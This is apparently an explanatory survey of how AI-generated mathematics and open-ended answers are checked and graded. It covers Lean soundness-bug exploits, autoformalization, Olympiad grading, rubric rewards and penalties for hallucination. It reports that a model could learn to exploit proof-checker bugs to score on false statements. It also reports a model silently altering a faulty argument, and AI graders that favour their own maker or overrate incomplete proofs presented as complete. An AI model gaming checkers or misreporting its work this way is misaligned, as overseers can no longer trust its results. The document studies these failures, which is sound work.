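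Lean code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. It may contain the placeholder `sorry`, add an assumption, or change a definition, for example so that every number counts as prime. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with *Comparator*. The user gives this tool a trusted copy of the statement, and it checks that the submitted code proves the same statement using only permitted assumptions. It can also send the proof to a second, independent kernel.

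Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows how the four questions work in practice. The site is written by AI and had 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, though two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean and needed repairs. The first question revealed the most problems. Thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, and 20 more were awaiting review. These were small files on one website, but the pattern is probably common, because kernels don't check the English text.

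### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, a proof exploited the kind of bug that the fourth question covers. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

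The disproof was false because Lean's kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same exploit could have "proved" any statement. Programmers call this a *soundness bug*. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a few lines and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

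Nanoda didn't have this bug. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar's proof also exploited a separate bug in nanoda. Two independent checkers are very unlikely to make the same mistake on an honest proof, but someone who searches for bugs in both can write a proof that exploits both. Openwall (2026), which publishes security advisories, quotes de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that, six days before the Collatz fix, the developers released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an OpenAI model.

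These cases refute Srivastava and Aggarwal's claim that a model can't trick a proof checker. A model trained on rewards from the kernel could learn to exploit a soundness bug, just as other models learned to exploit bad tests. It would then score well on every problem, even when the statement to be proved is false.

The bugs are less worrying for existing results than they sound. A formal proof is a file, so anyone can check it again after a bug is fixed, and a proof that doesn't rely on the bug will still pass. By late 2026, Lean included a command that checks a proof with its own kernel and four independently written ones. One of those four has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests such checkers on invalid proofs they should reject. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had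 soundness bugs too. According to Xena, nobody has yet asked all four questions about many of the OpenAI papers, but there is no reason to expect the code to fail.

### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Companies often publish a written paper together with a Lean proof. The paper's argument may be wrong even if Lean accepts the proof, although readers assume that Lean has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a recent ChatGPT model a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof.

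This happens because any proof Lean accepts usually counts as a success. The AI gets no reward for following the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses five. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the two use different methods and get different bounds on a term involving pressure.

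They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the written paper is wrong. The weaker bound was evidently enough to prove the theorem. A valid formal proof of the right statement remains valid even if the accompanying paper contains mistakes. But the Lean code doesn't certify the paper's intermediate steps, so a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work would have to check the written argument for it.

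Their paper also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text makes sense and can therefore be translated faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines a number as "the least $n$ for which this equation has no solution", and no such $n$ exists. A faithful translator should refuse to translate this. But Lean's operation for finding the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation compiles without an error. It is provably impossible for a computer to decide in general whether such an $n$ exists.

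This theorem rules out a translator that works perfectly on every possible text, but it has little bearing on how often translators fail on ordinary papers, where authors usually establish that a thing exists before they use it. More practical evidence comes from Meta's autoformalization of material from 26 textbooks, which Hales counts among the milestones of 2026. Meta reported that 56% of the statements in one of the books had been formalized, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and couldn't find a single accurately formalized statement. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

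*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method splits the written proof into parts and formalizes each one separately, rather than looking for any proof of the whole theorem. If the written argument has a gap, formalization tends to fail there, which shows the reader where to look. People can also review the translation, as they did in the tensor network project, where they caught valid proofs of statements that no longer matched the intended ones. Such work is slower, but Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, a group that includes several leading Lean experts, argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that it is worth the time. They support large-scale formalization but fear that doing it as fast as possible would cause lasting damage.

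### Is a checked proof enough?

Some mathematicians object to computer verification itself. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, teaching it and using it, and that long, unreadable computer verifications don't go through that process. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "an industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". In their view, solving a problem mechanically, without anyone understanding the solution, adds nothing living to mathematics.

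Hales has reason to disagree, because a panel of referees worked for years on his 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. He then led the project that produced the formal proof. What he values most in mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability" as a support for science. He also cites a 1997 result that type theory, the logic behind Lean, and ordinary set theory can each be translated into the other, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. The rules that Lean enforces are therefore about as safe as the ones mathematicians already use, and the mistake exposed in the Collatz episode was in a program rather than in those rules.

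Formal checking now has a better record than human refereeing at establishing whether a theorem is true. The human referees of the Kepler proof couldn't finish checking it, and nobody could check 13 million lines on Fermat by hand. DeMillo and Lipton's claim that acceptance is a social process holds up better, though perhaps not in the way they intended. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that their 1979 paper was right about this but wrong about where the social process would end up. People still have to argue about whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The repair of Lean's kernel was also social, since one person published the exploit, another found its cause and others reviewed the fix.

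*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that when people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it along the way, and that an exact checker removes this by-product. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as essentially an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof.

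Filippo Nuccio, one of Mathlib's maintainers, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). Nuccio argues that writing mathematics formally forces people to understand it better, and that the resulting code records what they understood. This is convincing for proofs that people formalize themselves, but harder to apply to a proof that AI agents write in 11 days and that no one has read. Even so, mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that even failed formal attempts improved their understanding of a problem, because Lean marked exactly which steps were still unproved.

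The disagreement sharpened on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous problem in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share, understand and gain insight from a real proof. By that definition, the hypothesis is still unproved. But their definition concerns what mathematicians should want from a proof, not whether this one is correct. Many mathematicians hoped a proof would bring methods they could use elsewhere, and they will have to work through the argument to find out whether this one does.

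## Judging written proofs and open-ended answers

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, and chat models answer most requests in ordinary prose. No program can reliably decide whether either is good, so developers need another way to judge them. The table lists the four main options, ordered from most to least fixed in advance.

| Judge | Fixed in advance | Main advantage | Main cost |
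|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference text | A complete good answer | Cheap, and gives the same result every time | Marks down good answers that differ from the reference |
| Rubric of yes-or-no points | What a good answer must contain | Allows different wording and shows which point is missing | Somebody must write the points, and errors outside them go unnoticed |
| General AI judge | Only general instructions | Works on any request without preparation | Can reward style over substance |
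| Human experts | Often only a scale | Can notice errors nobody expected | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

Developers often combine these methods. Olympiad graders, for example, are experts who use a reference solution and a kind of rubric. Olympiad proofs are a good place to start, because a proof can be judged against an objective standard even when nobody has written it in Lean.

### Marking Olympiad proofs

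Each Olympiad problem is worth seven points, and a *marking scheme* lists what earns them. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for given positive integers $k$ and $d$ and every large enough odd number $n$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ are all greater than $d$. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote a scheme for this problem in *Proof or Bluff?*. It gives one point for a formula that gives each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound itself, and one for showing how large $n$ has to be.

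Petrov and colleagues used such schemes to grade 11 reasoning models on all six problems. They began within hours of the problems' release, before any model could have trained on them, and added several newer models later. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution.

The best model on the USAMO problems, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. The original R1 averaged 2.0 points, less than 5%, although it had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, where only the final answer counts. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the need to write a proof doesn't explain the whole gap.

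Some of the mistakes seem to come from training on final answers. Models often checked a few small cases and extended the pattern without proving it, which is a decent way to guess a number but not a proof. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, then put only 2 in its answer box. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models presented their proofs as complete in all but two attempts, in which OpenAI's o3 stated that it had no rigorous solution.

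### Gold medals in ordinary language

These results were soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI reached the same score with an unreleased model but hadn't entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, three former medallists independently graded the OpenAI model's proofs and agreed on the scores. Both models worked in ordinary language, whereas a year earlier people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

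In 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), scored a perfect 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu sent its proofs to the IMO organizers for grading. Its model is the lightest in a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), so a perfect score no longer requires a company's largest model.

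The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the same six problems under a stricter standard, which gives 7 points for a complete proof and 0 if any essential step is unproved. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, but the less advanced models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs with two kinds of agent software.

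### Training a grader and a writer together

Reinforcement learning needs far more graded proofs than experts have time to mark. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs, then used its scores to train a model that writes them.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had one of its earlier models write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. DeepSeek used these scores to train a grader, a model that reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. The grader's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's, so it earns 0.5 if it gives 0.5 to a proof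 that an expert scored 0.

Under this reward, a grader that scores a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if none of the faults it lists exist. To fix this, experts also scored the grader's critiques, and DeepSeek used their scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed just as accurate.

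The writer produces a proof and then marks its own work in the same format. If the format is right, its reward is:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the rating of the writer's self-critique. Suppose the grader gives a proof 0. If the writer gave it 1, the reward is 0. If the writer gave it 0 and correctly identified the faults, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the writer gains a little by admitting a fault and much more by repairing it. Because failed proofs can now receive different rewards, GRPO can train the model even on a group in which every proof fails.

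As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and it could eventually learn to fool a fixed grader. DeepSeek therefore kept retraining the grader on new proofs. To label a proof, the grader examined it many times and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault. The proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or a 1 if no critique found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. In DeepSeek's checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But a proof with a mistake that the grader never notices would get a 1, and the next version of the grader would be trained on that label.

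The finished model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the AI grader's accuracy. The model used a lot of computing to produce them. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

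### How closely AI graders agree with experts

Petrov and colleagues had also asked three AI models to grade the USAMO proofs. They gave each grader the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. The table compares the AI graders' scores with the experts' scores, all out of 42, for four of the 11 models tested.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
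|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did. It also ranked QwQ first. Petrov and colleagues suspect that o3-mini found QwQ's simpler solutions easier to follow, and that it marked down two other models because their solutions were chaotic. The scores o4-mini gave were much closer to the experts', but it favoured models from its own maker, OpenAI. Across the full results, it overrated the four OpenAI models by an average of 8.5 points and the seven others by 2.8.

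More recent graders are better, though still short of expert level. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the same six USAMO problems and planted errors in them, which gave 48 proofs with known kinds of mistakes. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between the two graders' scores}}{\text{average squared gap if the scores were paired at random}}$$

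A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two graders' scores have an average squared gap of 2, and pairing their scores at random would give 8, kappa is 0.75. Because the formula squares the gaps, one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine disagreements of one point.

Two human experts grading the same proofs reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.76. They gave the same score to 58% of the proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%. No AI grader reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best kappa was 0.53, because the grader also had to work out how to solve the problem. The 0.53 figure is more relevant to new research, where no reference solution exists.

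The AI graders were often too generous. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave an average of 1.35 points too many out of 7. Taking the most common of 16 grades helped only slightly. Ospanov and colleagues did better by making a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63, compared with at most 0.46 for a vote among 16 grades, but it didn't help the best of the four models they tried it on. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 48 proofs of six problems. Google has since moved to Gemini 4, so the newest graders may come closer to the experts' grades.

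Voting can't remove errors that all the judges share. If 16 judges each independently miss a flaw half the time, they all miss it only once in 65,536 cases, but if none of them can recognize that kind of flaw, they all miss it every time. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 IMO, which ran into a similar problem. The system wrote, checked and revised proofs much as DeepSeekMath-V2 did. Its first round produced 384 proofs per problem, each with 16 AI judgments.

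The official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own judges had estimated about 32, and a separate panel of AI models that graded the proofs afterwards gave roughly the same total. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI judges gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot". An error of two points is small over a whole contest but more serious for someone who wants to know whether a particular proof is right.

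### Comparing an answer with a reference

Developers can write down what a good answer to an open-ended question looks like, even though there is no equivalent of a valid proof. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A good answer would advise against it, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

The simplest approach is to store a good reply and reward the model for using the same sequences of words. BLEU, a standard measure of this overlap, treats every word alike, so a reply can lose as much of its score for using a different greeting as for leaving out a warning about danger.

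Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compare only the important words in a reply and a reference answer. Before training, a language model picks out the reference's key points and a few keywords for each. During training, a program finds the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts. The content score is the length of this series divided by the number of keywords in whichever text has more, so repeating keywords doesn't help. Other small programs check style, such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

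This takes very little compute, because no judge has to run during training, but it rewards words rather than meaning. Suppose the keywords for one point are "warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "bleeding", in that order. The correct sentence "Ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding" has only two of them in the right order and scores 2/3. The dangerous sentence "Warfarin and ibuprofen never cause bleeding" scores 3/3. Jiang and colleagues use three references per question and keep the best match for each point, which makes the order matter less, but the sentence with "never" would still get full marks.

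### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric can capture meaning because the judge, usually a language model, decides whether the reply makes each point, whatever its wording. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used such rubrics to train models. Here is a possible rubric for the warfarin question, with scores for two replies.

| Does the reply... | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
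| advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it? | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| explain that the combination can cause bleeding? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| name a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care, such as black stools? | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| suggest paracetamol as the usual alternative? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| recommend asking a pharmacist or doctor? | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **12** | **15** |

Reply A tells the user in three plain sentences to avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk, to try paracetamol for a day or two instead, and to ask a pharmacist first. Its reward is 12/15, or 0.80, and the table shows what is missing. Reply B is longer and warmer and makes all five points, so it gets the full 1.00. But it also wrongly says that paracetamol has no effect on warfarin, so the user can take it every day for months. Regular use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect and lead to bleeding.

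The more dangerous reply, B, scores higher because nobody thought to include a criterion about long-term paracetamol. A 5-point penalty for this claim would reduce B's score to 10/15, or 0.67, and put A ahead. A doctor who reads both replies could notice the error without such a rule. A general AI judge might notice it too, or might rate the reply highly for its warmth and detail. As with a flawed checker, training a model against this rubric could make such errors more common.

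### What references and rubrics gain

Jiang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and several kinds of reward. The table shows the models' average scores on five tests of how well they follow open-ended instructions.

| Source of the reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 | 12.6 |
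| Word overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Rubric, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks from references | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Random rewards, which had greatly improved Qwen's mathematics scores in other experiments, had almost no effect here. The rubric did about as well as the reward model. No run used GPT-4o-mini as a judge without the rubric under the same training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rubric itself contributed.

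The reference-based reward can be roughly compared with a plain AI judge. The researchers took versions of the two models that could already follow instructions, had GPT-4o-mini pick the best and worst of five replies to each request, and trained the models directly on those choices. With the reference-based reward, the smaller model scored 3.3 points higher and the larger one 2.4 points higher, though some of this advantage may come from the different training method.

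Fine-tuning a model to imitate 100,000 good answers also worked well. It gave scores of 30.5 and 38.5, close to what the reference-based reward achieved with 10,000 requests. Fine-tuning may therefore be the better choice for a developer who has plenty of examples.

Most of the five tests rely on AI judges, so the scores partly measure the judges' preferences. IFEval is an exception because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a minimum number of words. On this test, the larger model scored 47.8% with the reference-based reward, 43.9% with the rubric and 43.2% with the reward model. This improvement is real but expected, because the reference-based method trains on similar checks of length and format.

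### Finding a judge's mistakes

A developer can easily test whether a judge prefers longer answers by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and asking for a new score, which shouldn't go up. The same approach works for style. If a judge gives a clumsy proof 2 points and a polished version of the same argument 5, the extra 3 points are for presentation. Some benchmarks try to correct for length. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, used a version of AlpacaEval's score that adjusts for reply length.

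Comparing several judges can also expose problems. For QwQ's proofs, o4-mini's total was 7.1 and o3-mini's was 23.8, so at least one was badly wrong, which a developer could tell without paying an expert. Developers should send experts cases like this, along with some on which the judges agree, because NVIDIA's two sets of AI judges agreed with each other and were still too generous.

Disagreement between graders is harder to interpret for open-ended answers than for proofs. Two experts who give a proof 2 and 6 points can go through the argument together and find out who missed something. But if they disagree about whether a condolence letter is too formal, both may be right about how it would affect different readers. Averaging their scores would hide this, so it's more useful to record both scores and the reasons for them.

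## Training and scoring a model to say it does not know

Even a perfectly accurate grader can encourage false answers if "I don't know" scores no higher than a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible false statement like this a *hallucination* and declining to answer *abstention*.

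Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces some false statements even if all the training text is true. In their account, later training and testing fail to remove these errors because guessing usually scores better than saying "I don't know".

### Why true text still leads to false statements

The argument about pretraining compares writing a text with answering a yes-or-no question about it: is this output valid? Suppose there are $V$ valid texts and $E$ plausible but false ones. In an imaginary test, half the examples come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are false texts picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/E$, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

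$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

The error rate is the probability that the model produces a false text, and $m$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The ratio $V/E$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, concerns the texts to which the model assigns a probability above $1/E$. It is the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's own output. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because, if the two shares differed, simply scaling those texts' probabilities up or down would lower the cross-entropy loss.

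The proof uses the fact that twice $m$ is the share of false texts the model accepts plus the share of training text it rejects. If the model accepts $k$ false texts, each has a probability above $1/E$, so the model writes one of them more than $k/E$ of the time. If it rejects a share $q$ of the training text, at least $q - \delta$ of its own output must also consist of texts with a probability of at most $1/E$. There are only $V$ valid texts, so at most $V/E$ of that output can be valid, and the rest is false.

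Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. With $m = 1/2$, $V/E = 1/364$ and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

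A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like its training text, so $\delta$ is large and the formula sets no useful limit. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer from a fixed database and a calculator and abstain on everything else. The limit applies to base models, which closely imitate their training text.

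### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are a hard case because one person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The link comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work, defines the *missing mass* as the probability that a new example is absent from the training sample. Turing's estimate of it is the share of examples that occur once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people who aren't in the collection. A model could memorize every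 birthday it saw, including those it saw once, and still have an error rate near 20%, because the errors come from these unseen people.

The full formula subtracts several corrections from the share $s$ of facts that appear once:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $E$ is the number of wrong answers per question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 appears because both the right date and "I don't know" are valid replies. The formula holds with at least 99% probability. If $s$ is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with a million, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large collections.

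The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users ask about the same people in the same proportions as the training text does, that birthdays are random and independent, and that each birthday can be written in only one way. The errors in real text would probably make the model worse. But a finished product has had further training and may search the web or abstain, so the 20% does not predict how often a product will be wrong.

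Some errors do not involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues treat V3's error as a weakness of the model rather than a gap in its training text, because language models read tokens, not letters.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

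Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 20% sure can expect 0.2 points from a guess and none from "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam where a blank answer always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

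Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model is 95% sure of its answers to 60 of them and 20% sure of its answers to the other 40, and both figures are accurate. The table compares answering everything with abstaining on the hard 40.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

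Under ordinary scoring, the model that makes nearly twelve times as many errors gets the higher score. This happens with real models too. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The repair is to make errors cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score from answering is:

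$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

This is above zero when $c$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$ and solve for the cost, which gives $\lambda = t/(1-t)$. A threshold of 50% requires a cost of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% case, but a cost of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

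Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its confidence threshold, so that a model can adapt to it and developers needn't agree on one correct penalty. They also recommend that mainstream benchmarks adopt such scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. This seems right for tests that companies compete on, but a penalty helps only if a model's confidence is related to its chance of being right.

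### Measuring whether doubt matches errors

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, and 60% confident in each of another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

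A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. *AUROC* measures how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

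The *Brier score* is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For a wrong answer, the squared difference is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30% confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is best when it reports 70% confidence.

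Most users see only the model's wording, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models and found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". The models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but hedging identified wrong answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

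Each question also had a version with the key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of these cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. The difference in how often they hedged their wrong answers was too small to be reliable. The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, and the researchers switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, so the models might express more doubt in normal use.

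### What happens when a penalty is used in training

Developers can also include a penalty for wrong answers in the reward for reinforcement learning. Ideally, the model would then learn to abstain exactly when its chance of being right is below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this in *Honesty Is a Race* with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a version of GRPO and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong or unreadable answer.

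Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers to the training problems were right. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining have the same average reward when the penalty $\lambda$ is $0.701/0.299$, or 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the model would keep answering below this penalty and abstain above it. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties.

| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | Penalty in points | Result on 500 new problems |
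|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | Abstains on 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | Abstains on 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.9 | Still answers 94% |
| 4 | 9.4 | Abstains on 99% or more in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those problems would have scored better than abstaining, so the model had learned to abstain in general rather than to judge what it could solve. The penalty was close to the 9 points that correspond to a 90% confidence threshold, so a penalty that makes sense for scoring a finished model can, when used in training, teach a weaker model to abstain even on problems it can solve.

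With the penalty at 1.25 times the predicted threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy improved. At that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining if accuracy is above about 75%, and the model passed this level within 40 steps. At four times the threshold, it would have needed 90% accuracy, but it reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs before it stopped answering. After that, it had no more right answers to learn from.

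### When training teaches a model to bluff

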